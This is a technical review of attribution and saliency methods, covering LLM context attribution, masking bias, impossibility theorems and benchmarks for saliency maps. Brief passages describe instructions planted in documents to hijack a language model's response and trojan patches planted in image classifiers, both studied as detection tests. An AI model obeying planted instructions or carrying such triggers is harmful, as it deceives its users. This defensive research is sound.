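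The tests measured how well the scores predicted the effects of deletions, so they favoured methods based on deletions. That can't explain the result against one-at-a-time removal, which is also based on deletions. Repetition in the text may explain part of that result. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one alone changes little, just as hiding B or C alone does in the four-cell picture.

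Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted instructions in documents to hijack the model's response. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A query-only score is useful here, though it only flags text for someone to inspect. Longer inputs require more computation. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces statements through conversations between users and AI agents, used 64 passes over the whole conversation for each ContextCite call, compared with one for attention-based methods.

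Other work tries to reduce the computation needed to remove passages one at a time. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists earlier shortcuts, such as reusing stored computations, testing large blocks of text before small ones, and querying a model that takes less compute to run. Assuming the model's behaviour is stable, it studies how many calls are enough to guarantee good estimates of the effect of removing each passage, for all passages simultaneously.

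### Interactions between words

As LIME's weights for "not bad" showed, a separate score for each word can't describe a phrase whose meaning depends on the combination. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, therefore look for groups of inputs that act together. They write the output for every mask as a sum over groups k:

$$f(m)=\sum_k(-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}F(k)$$

where m lists which inputs are visible and ⟨m, k⟩ counts the visible inputs in group k. A large F(k) means that the group has a strong joint effect. In the four-cell model, the terms for single cells account for the 73% of the variance that a linear fit captures. The terms for AB, AC, BC and ABC account for the other 27%. Every term that includes D is zero.

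With 100 words there are 2¹⁰⁰ groups, so testing each is impossible. SPEX relies on most of the terms being close to zero. It chooses masks that sort the groups into bins, so that many bins contain only one large term. It then shifts the masks in a planned way, and the resulting sign changes identify the words in the group, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy line. The number of queries is roughly

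$$C\,2^b\,t\log n$$

With Kang and colleagues' settings of C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, SPEX needs about 38,000 queries for 1,000 inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of language models up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input alone, but it can fail when many interactions between inputs are large.

Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model. They gave it a modified version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. 92.1% of the time, the model still rejected the statement that one should not pull it. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the famous version of the problem.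 The interaction fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. Rewriting the puzzle without the familiar words would be a better test.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of queries by about a factor of ten. The method relies on the observation that when a large group of inputs has a strong joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually do too. The four-cell model has this pattern, since ABC and all its subgroups have non-zero terms. Decision trees learn such functions easily, so ProxySPEX fits a collection of trees to the model's outputs on random masks and computes the interactions from them. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

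Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n queries for n inputs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 when n is 100. On four datasets, ProxySPEX was on average 15 to 25% more faithful than a LASSO fit. The gap widened with more queries, because a linear fit stops improving once it has captured each input's separate effect. In earlier tests on three of the datasets, SHAP scores predicted the outputs for masked inputs worse than a constant would. Shapley values also predict the four-cell model's outputs poorly under random masks, though not nearly as poorly as in those tests.

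### When the interface returns only text

All of these language-model methods need a probability or a score, but some closed interfaces return only text. Comparing newly generated responses is noisy and expensive, so two recent methods use substitutes.

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) gives the closed model's response to a smaller open model, then masks parts of the prompt and measures the probability the open model assigns to the response. This avoids most of the calls to the closed model, and the scores were more informative than those from removing one part of the prompt at a time. But they show which parts make the response likely under the open model, and the closed model may have used others.

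*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a substitute for each closed model. The substitute learns from collected prompts and responses how well a sentence in a response fits a sentence in a prompt. A smaller network then learns to estimate how much each prompt sentence influenced a chosen response sentence. Like Dabkowski and Gal's masking network, it predicts quickly, without further queries to the model it explains. Someone who needs to rely on a particular score can check it by deleting the highlighted sentence from the prompt and querying the closed model again, several times if its responses vary.

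## Failures that black-box methods share or add

Deleting part of a photograph leaves a hole that software has to fill, whereas a prompt is still readable after a sentence is deleted. Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and RISE compute importance scores from the model's response to the filled-in pictures. A drop in the model's output score may therefore come from the filling rather than the missing evidence.

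### What masking does to a classifier

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022), ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts were blacked out. The masked photograph was full of black squares, like a crossword, so the network was probably classifying the mask. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

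Blacking out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in many ImageNet pictures distorted the network's predictions. With half of each picture covered, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with only a quarter covered, they had largely lost their connection to the picture. The network also changed its answers quickly when the least relevant squares were removed first. This is a serious problem for removal methods, because a score can fall even when the covered square contained no evidence.

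The bias also affects LIME. Jain and colleagues explained the same predictions with eight different fill colours and compared the top regions for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones did. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) covered irrelevant areas of a brain scan and left the tumour visible. A vision transformer that had found the tumour in the original scan then predicted "healthy". A removal method would count the covered areas as evidence for the tumour.

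Jain and colleagues found that retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with half of their squares missing reduced the problem, but the explanation then describes the retrained network rather than the original.

### Painting over the hole

Another remedy is to fill the hole with plausible content. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) combined LIME with LaMa, a network that fills gaps in photographs. The altered pictures looked much more natural than those made with LIME's usual patches of average colour. They scored 6.7, against 30.5 for the patches, on a measure that compares a network's internal responses to real and altered pictures (lower is better).

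However, an inpainter that perfectly restored the hidden object would score very well on that measure, and LaMa sometimes does restore it. In one picture, the mask left a thin fringe of three rose hips uncovered, and LaMa used the fringe to paint them in again. Widening the mask by a few pixels covered the fringe, and LaMa then painted background instead.

To test the explanations, Lindl and colleagues cropped 100 pictures to their highlighted regions and checked how well the network still recognised them. Plain LIME scored −1.63 on average, and widening the regions by 3 pixels improved the score to −1.82 (lower is better). This gain is equivalent to making the crop 17% smaller without lowering the class probability. Widening by 8 pixels lost about two-thirds of the gain. Each explanation took about 12 seconds, compared with 4 for plain LIME.

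Inpainting also makes the score measure what a region adds to its surroundings. If one headlight of a car is still visible, the inpainter may paint the hidden one back, so hiding that headlight doesn't change the classifier's output, however much the classifier uses it.

### Switching off parts of the model

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, object that a generative model adds another black box to the explanation. They leave the picture alone and switch off the parts of the network that respond to the hidden region. Their method for convolutional networks, ConvAD, carries the mask through the network alongside the picture. At each convolution, it calculates the fraction of each value's inputs that came from visible areas and sets the value to zero if that fraction is at or below a threshold. When nothing is hidden, the network's output is unchanged.

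Chanchal and colleagues used ConvAD to look for small sets of pixels that preserve the class, and compared them with sets found using four fixed fillings. For a picture of an ibex, EfficientNet-V2 classified the sets from all four fillings as an ibex, although none included any of the ibex itself. The set from ConvAD included part of the animal.

They then pasted the sets onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the network still predicted the same class. ConvAD's sets did 30 to 40% better on average, and no fixed filling was consistently the best alternative. When the backgrounds were other photographs, ConvAD's sets preserved the class only about 20% of the time at the strictest setting, so even these sets depend heavily on what surrounds them.

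Hiding parts of an image is simpler with vision transformers. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for the hidden patches, so nothing had to be filled in. The transformer usually kept its prediction even with large parts of the picture missing, and LIME's results no longer depended on a fill colour.

Both remedies lose architecture independence, one of the main reasons for using a black-box method. ConvAD works only on convolutional networks and token dropping only on transformers, and both require access to the network's internals. Switching off activations can also violate implementation invariance. Suppose one network computes h = x and outputs h, while another computes h = x + 1 and outputs h − 1. Both output x for every input, but setting h to zero changes the output to 0 in the first network and −1 in the second.

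ConvAD also leaks some information from the hidden region at the edge of the mask, because a filter there covers both visible and hidden pixels and the method can't separate their effects.

### Correcting the model's responses

Two recent methods deal with the problem using only the model's outputs. One, MCal by Sridhar and colleagues, corrects the logits z of masked inputs by replacing them with Wz + b. It fits W and b so that masked inputs get the class that the model gave the intact input. On several medical datasets, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, and on brain scans it also improved the rankings from LIME and SHAP.

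The training target is debatable, though, because it stays "tumour" even if the mask covers the whole tumour. The correction may therefore restore a score that should have fallen. The measure of bias is also incomplete because it only compares how often the model predicts each class with and without masks. If masking changed ten predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" and ten others from "healthy" to "tumour", the measured bias would be zero.

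*DECAF* (You, 2026) sorts a model's responses to partly hidden inputs instead of correcting them. It compares two versions of an input that differ in one factor, such as the same dog on two backgrounds, and gradually reveals both. If the model's scores for the complete versions differ, the method counts earlier differences in the same direction as evidence and those in the opposite direction as contradiction. If the final scores are nearly equal, it counts all earlier differences as fragility. For example, the scores might differ by 0.4 when both pictures are half visible but by only 0.01 when both are complete. A method that looked only at the half-visible pictures would report a large effect that doesn't exist for the complete ones.

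In tests on 72 image classifiers, changing only how the pictures appeared raised the total response by nearly 80%. The evidence component barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. This suggests that the method can separate real effects from artifacts of masking. But the method needs a realistic second version of the input, and fragility can have other causes, such as a prediction close to the boundary between two classes.

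### Instability from noise, sampling and segmentation

Explanations can also change when the model's prediction doesn't. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured how far the scores e(x) can move when the input moves slightly:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert e(x')-e(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2}$$

For each of 100 MNIST digits, one study searched for the nearby input that most disrupted the explanation. It tested LIME, SHAP, occlusion and four methods that use gradients or a backward pass. Small input changes affected every method, but LIME most of all. The study attributes LIME's result to its scoring of a few large regions, which means a small change in the input can alter a whole block of the map.

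The comparison between gradient and perturbation methods is only approximate. L̂ depends on the scale of each method's scores, since multiplying every score by ten multiplies L̂ by ten without changing how the map looks. The search also tried only 40 inputs for LIME and SHAP and 200 for the others, which probably made LIME and SHAP look more stable than they are. On the other hand, LIME draws random masks, so its scores differ between runs even on the same input. Dividing that difference by a very small change in the input can produce a large L̂ that has little to do with the input.

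To isolate the effect of random sampling, Lindl and colleagues ran LIME ten times on each of 100 pictures, keeping the regions fixed, and compared the rankings of the ten strongest regions. Agreement averaged 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings, so plain LIME was fairly repeatable at its default settings. The version with LaMa was slightly less repeatable, at 0.852.

The way software divides the picture can matter more. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains that the number of regions depends on the picture and the segmentation algorithm. In the four-cell car picture, occlusion gave headlights B and C scores of 0 as separate cells. If the software puts both headlights in one region, with the same model and picture, hiding that region lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1, so the region scores 0.8. The headlights' combined Shapley value also rises, from 0.267 to 0.4.

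Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tried several segmentation algorithms on biological images in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* and found large differences. Quick-Shift, LIME's default, produced the regions that least matched areas marked by a person, and Compact-Watershed produced the best match. A close match isn't enough to choose an algorithm, because the network may have used areas the person didn't mark. *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that a single region can contain parts of different objects, and recommends asking an expert in the subject to help draw the regions. That could make the scores easier to interpret, but the expert's expectations would limit what the explanation can reveal.

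Someone can also deliberately build a model that misleads LIME and SHAP about what it uses, as Sridhar and colleagues note.

### Equal attributions for opposite behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit that more samples and better fillings can't remove, because it applies even to exact scores. The limit concerns questions about how a model behaves near an input, such as whether slightly raising an applicant's income would raise their chance of getting a loan.

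The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output over the baseline if it is a set of inputs. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

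The setting must also meet two conditions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of x that the question is about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough.

A model with one feature is enough to show the idea. Take x = 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does in between:

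| Model | Slope at x = 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 ReLU(x) − 2.5 ReLU(x − 0.8) | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 + \|x − 0.5\| | 1 | 0 |

The first two models have the same attribution, but a small increase in x raises the output of one and lowers that of the other. The first and third models are identical near x = 1 but have different attributions. In general, someone can choose any behaviour near x and then adjust the function near the baseline to get any attribution they like. Adding features doesn't help, because a network with many inputs can still depend on only one, and linearity and completeness then fix that feature's score in the same way.

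Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's conclusion as a statistical test. Suppose the user wants to tell models that rise near x from models that fall. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly answering "rising" for the rising model on which the user does worst, and specificity is the same for "falling". The theorem says that for any rule based only on the attributions,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

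"No better than random guessing" here means a total of at most 1. A coin toss gets ½ + ½, and always answering "rising" gets 1 + 0. The theorem limits what a user can guarantee for every model in the class, so it doesn't imply that the sign of a SHAP score is wrong for half of all trained networks.

To examine less extreme cases, Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a family of simple curves with a random coefficient. Under their assumptions, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the curve between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

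Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images. The image test was hard because it used changes to single pixels, which usually have little effect on a classifier. A test with larger regions might have given better results.

The theorem applies to SHAP as well as integrated gradients because it depends only on the two properties of their scores, not on whether a method uses the model's internals. The gradient isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can reliably detect whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes in a feature. Occlusion and RISE aren't complete either, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but they may still be unreliable.

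### Asking the model directly

Some people draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit. But the third model in the table has an attribution of exactly zero, and its output still changes with its input.

They recommend defining the question first and then querying the model about it. Suppose someone wants to know whether the output ever moves by at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of input, then n randomly chosen queries never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real dependence with a guaranteed probability of

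$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. For ten features that can all change at once, such as the pixels of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that reaching just over 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Checking only whether removing the whole watermark changes the output takes two queries.

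The guarantee relies on the limit L, and some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how a model could classify other inputs more than the prediction alone does. For tabular data, they prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Counterfactual explanations, which identify the closest input that would get a different label, are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but become informative if the function can't change too quickly. So testing an edited picture shows how the model responds to that picture, but predicting how the model responds to other pictures requires more queries or some knowledge of how simple the model is.

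### Rankings that change when someone retrains the model

A different impossibility theorem concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider features that are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio. They ask for a ranking with three properties:

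- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher importance score.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

"Complete" therefore doesn't refer to scores adding up to the output. Caraker and colleagues also wrongly describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proof that a method can't have both completeness and linearity, although SHAP has both.

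The proof's main assumption, the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, some possible model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. Under this assumption, no ranking of the features can be complete, stable and faithful to every model. Suppose a complete ranking puts income above the debt ratio, two features in such a group. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for every model. But some model gives the debt ratio a higher score, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. The same contradiction arises if the ranking puts the debt ratio above income.

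Correlation between inputs makes the assumption realistic. If two inputs are always equal, the models 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ give identical predictions but rank the inputs in opposite orders. Random details of training may determine which model someone gets. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

To avoid this problem, their method, DASH, gives up completeness. It trains many models with different random seeds and averages the sizes of their SHAP scores. In the example, each input averages 1.5, so DASH reports a tie. On synthetic data, the order of correlated features differed between repeated runs 16 to 19% of the time with single models, and 3 to 4% of the time with averages over 25 models. But for two features in a breast cancer dataset, the order still reversed 29.8% of the time with 25 models, and the reversals stopped only at 50 models.

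The theorem is less restrictive than the paper's subtitle, "No Feature Ranking Is Faithful, Stable, and Complete Under Collinearity", might suggest. The features of one fixed model can still be ranked, since sorting them by that model's own scores is faithful and, if no scores are equal, complete. The model 2x₁ + x₂ responds more strongly to x₁, and the average hides this. A customer who was refused a loan needs to know about the model the bank used, not the average of 25 models it could have trained. Caraker and colleagues accept this for debugging, where they recommend reporting the single model's scores with a warning about instability. An outsider with only query access also can't use DASH, because it requires training new models.

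### The objection about mechanism

Some researchers think that any method applied to a finished model starts too late. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that standard training rewards only accurate predictions and doesn't create variables that both explain the prediction and help produce it. Explanations computed after training can succeed but aren't guaranteed to, whether the method uses gradients or removes parts of the input.

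The objection applies more strongly to black-box methods, because no number of queries can reveal how a model works inside. The earlier networks f and g compute the same function, so queries can't distinguish them, and someone who wants to repair a particular layer has to look inside the network. DECAF has a similar acknowledged limit, since it describes a model's responses without inferring what caused them.

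Defenders of black-box methods can reply that the methods were never meant to answer that question. Fong and Vedaldi's masks, for example, mainly concern what a network does rather than how. Günther and colleagues likewise treat mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, as a separate field from explaining predictions after training. The reply is fair as long as people make claims only about inputs and outputs. The source-tag experiment showed that the tag changes the horse classifier's answer, but not which part of the classifier detects the tag.

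## Tests of whether saliency maps are accurate and useful

The source-tag experiment settled one question about one classifier, but anyone choosing a saliency method needs to know how well it works across many pictures. Researchers have judged maps by three standards. A faithful map accurately shows which parts of a picture the model relied on. A plausible map marks what a person would have marked. A useful map helps someone do a task, such as spotting a faulty model.

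### One map, three standards

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that looks for cancer in X-rays from two hospitals. One is a cancer centre that prints a timestamp in the corner of its images, so the network can learn to predict cancer from the timestamp instead of the tissue. If it does, a faithful saliency map marks the timestamp and not the tumour that a radiologist would outline. An engineer deciding whether to release the network needs to see that it relies on the timestamp. A map that marked the tumour would give the engineer false reassurance, because it would match the radiologist's judgement but misrepresent how the network made its prediction.

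A faithful map can also be useless. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) reverses RISE, scoring pixels by how much the model's response changes when they are removed. The paper describes the resulting maps as faithful to the model but almost entirely incomprehensible to people.

Researchers still confuse plausibility with faithfulness. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* measures how well its maps overlap with the outlines of objects and presents the result as support for improved faithfulness, but this overlap shows only that a map is plausible.

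### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores that need no human annotation. For the deletion score, software removes pixels from the picture, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the probability of the class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, and a good map has a small area because the probability falls early. For the insertion score, software starts with a heavily blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map has a large area.

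In the four-cell picture of a car, the model outputs 0.9 if it sees the body A and at least one of the headlights B and C, and 0.1 otherwise. D is sky. Three rankings of the cells get these scores:

| Ranking, most important first | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A, D, B, C | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B, C, A, D | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The deletion score doesn't penalise putting the sky second, because removing A has already brought the output down to 0.1. The insertion score does penalise it, but by the same amount as ranking both headlights above the body. Both scores also depend only on the ranking, so the RISE map, which gives the sky a misleading 0.4, scores as well as the Shapley values.

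The results also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues paint deleted pixels a constant colour instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They don't insert pixels onto a plain canvas, because an oval region on a plain background might look like a balloon. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison that found very little agreement among tests of this kind. For example, a method can do well when the test removes the most important pixels first and badly when it removes the least important first.

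### Removing pixels and retraining

The class probability may also fall because the network has never seen pictures with holes in them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information had survived but the original network couldn't use it.

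Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), builds on this. They computed a map for every training and test picture and replaced between 10 and 90% of the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring. They then trained five new networks from scratch on the damaged pictures. If the map had found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly. As controls, they also ranked pixels at random and with an edge detector. The experiment took 540 damaged datasets.

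This is the accuracy of the new networks, in per cent, after the removal of 90% of the pixels. Lower is better for the method:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient, with signs | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
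| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse still on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs. New networks trained on pictures without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest still reached 65.02% accuracy, less than two points below the result for intact pictures. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad did far better than everything else.

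Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods did worse than random ranking at every level of removal. Their figures show one small exception, in which guided backpropagation beat random ranking on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed. More importantly, they ranked pixels by signed scores, which puts a pixel with a strongly negative derivative at the bottom, whereas the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues uses absolute values. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which gives the same ranking as absolute values, the basic methods did slightly better than random. Their poor results were therefore partly due to the use of signed scores.

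Retraining creates another problem, because the new network is not the one the map explains. If a network uses only x₁, and x₂ carries the same information, the correct map marks x₁. After x₁ is removed, a new network can learn from x₂ and be just as accurate, so ROAR gives the correct map a bad score. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed, which is one reason they test several levels of removal.

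### Holes that carry information

The shape of the removed area can also give the answer away. Rong and colleagues describe a task in which the class is whether an object lies on the left or the right of the picture. A good map marks the object, so the hole appears on the same side as the object did. A new network can read the class from the position of the hole and keep its accuracy, which makes the good map look bad. Write C for the class, M for the shape of the hole and x′ for the filled picture, and let I measure how much one of these reveals about another. Then

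$$I(C;x') = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side of the equation determines how accurate the new network can be. ROAR is supposed to measure only the first term on the right, the class information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the class information in the shape of the hole. The third term cancels the second if the filling hides the hole well, but is zero if the hole is plainly visible. Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD, therefore fills holes with noisy estimates that make them hard to see. ROAD also skips the retraining, which cuts the computation by up to 99%.

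ROAR and ROAD share another bias, towards blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting half of each bird photograph without using any model. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 70.99% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28.15% when they formed one randomly chosen rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so deleting scattered pixels destroys little of it.

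Hooker and colleagues also used scattered pixels as their random control, which any method that marks compact regions could easily beat. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects. A control that removed a random rectangle might have come much closer to those two methods' results.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps, which improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Blurring can't add information about the model, so they correctly conclude that a better result doesn't necessarily mean a more informative map. But blurring can make a noisy map a better guide by averaging out the noise, so some of the improvement may be real. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of the bias because it contains no information about any model.

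The same pattern appears in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which ran ROAR on small colour pictures. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did best. The paper suggests that their smooth maps may have helped, and its own method gave similar results after its maps were smoothed.

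### Pictures with a planted answer

Zhou and colleagues avoided these problems by deciding in advance what the network would have to use. They collected photographs of similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. They then altered every picture that had one of the two labels, by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. A network could be accurate only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy.

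For these networks, a correct map should put nearly all its score in the region F that the alteration can affect:

$$\text{share}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Zhou and colleagues tested the gradient map, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, with an average 69% share of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. No method consistently came close to 100%. An evenly spread map would get 40%, so SHAP was about halfway between an uninformative map and a perfect one.

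The methods were often better at marking a watermark than the place where one was missing. LIME, for example, can hide a watermark but cannot add one to a picture that lacks it. When a model chooses a label because the watermark is missing, the map may therefore mislead people about the real reason. No method was reliable on subtle alterations, which are the ones people most need help finding.

Random labels make it more certain what a correct saliency map should show than in earlier tests. According to Zhou and colleagues, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* assumes that a network classifying backgrounds should depend on an object correlated with the label, although the network could rely on the background alone. *AttributionLab* (2023) removes this uncertainty by using entirely synthetic settings, but acknowledges that they may seem primitive compared with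 real data and networks.

The target of 100% is harder for some methods to meet than others. A network that searches the whole picture for a watermark may be sensitive to small changes far from the actual watermark, and an exact gradient map would have high scores there. SHAP scores measure contribution, which is closer to what the test is meant to measure.

### Hidden triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that an attacker might use to make a network give a wrong output. They pasted a small patch into one in every 3,000 training pictures and changed those pictures' labels. After training, one such patch, a smiley-face emoji, made the network label a picture "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, wherever in the picture it appeared.

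They ran 16 saliency methods on 100 pictures containing such patches, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 network, and correlated each map with the true position of the patch. For comparison, they did the same with an edge detector. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling beat it on average, though not by much. All five are black-box methods. The plain gradient map was the only gradient-based method that beat the edge detector on average. Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not.

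Kernel SHAP was the only one of the six black-box methods that didn't beat the edge detector. It estimates the same Shapley values as the sampling method that succeeded, so it probably failed because of its settings or sampling error.

Occlusion did better partly because each trigger was a compact patch, and hiding a square of the image is a good way to find one. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion works poorly for features that are very small, very large or spread over several places. They also think trojans may be easier to find than ordinary faults, because networks learn them so strongly.

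All 16 methods also had the advantage of receiving a picture that already contained the trigger. An engineer who had such a picture could see the network's wrong answer without using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues also tested methods that generate images of possible triggers from scratch. Even with the best of these, fewer than half of the participants picked the right trigger from a list of eight.

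### Cues that nobody is looking for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user doesn't know what fault to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, every image in one class had the same cue, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Networks trained on these sets relied on the cue, and the researchers confirmed that other networks ignored it.

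They used four methods, all of which need gradients or a modified backward pass. On pictures with a tag, they measured how closely each map resembled a map of the tag alone, using SSIM:

| Pictures and network | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, network relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, network ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
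| Dogs, network relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, network ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag almost as clearly when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it. For the dog pictures, the gradient map resembled the tag slightly more when the network ignored the tag. A person who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned very little about whether the network used it. If someone looked only at networks that relied on the tag, the methods would seem to work, guided backpropagation best of all.

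A user who doesn't suspect the tag may have only ordinary pictures to test the network with. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on such pictures and concluded that the maps did not clearly reveal the fault. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two networks' maps was between 0.32 and 0.42 for the gradient map, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. These scores are low, but gradient maps are noisy, so the maps of two sound networks might differ as much.

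No method could have done well here, because a faithful map can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture. Black-box methods have the same limit, since they can hide parts of a picture but can't determine what to add. Blurred backgrounds were harder still, and the maps didn't reliably reveal them even when the cue was known and present.

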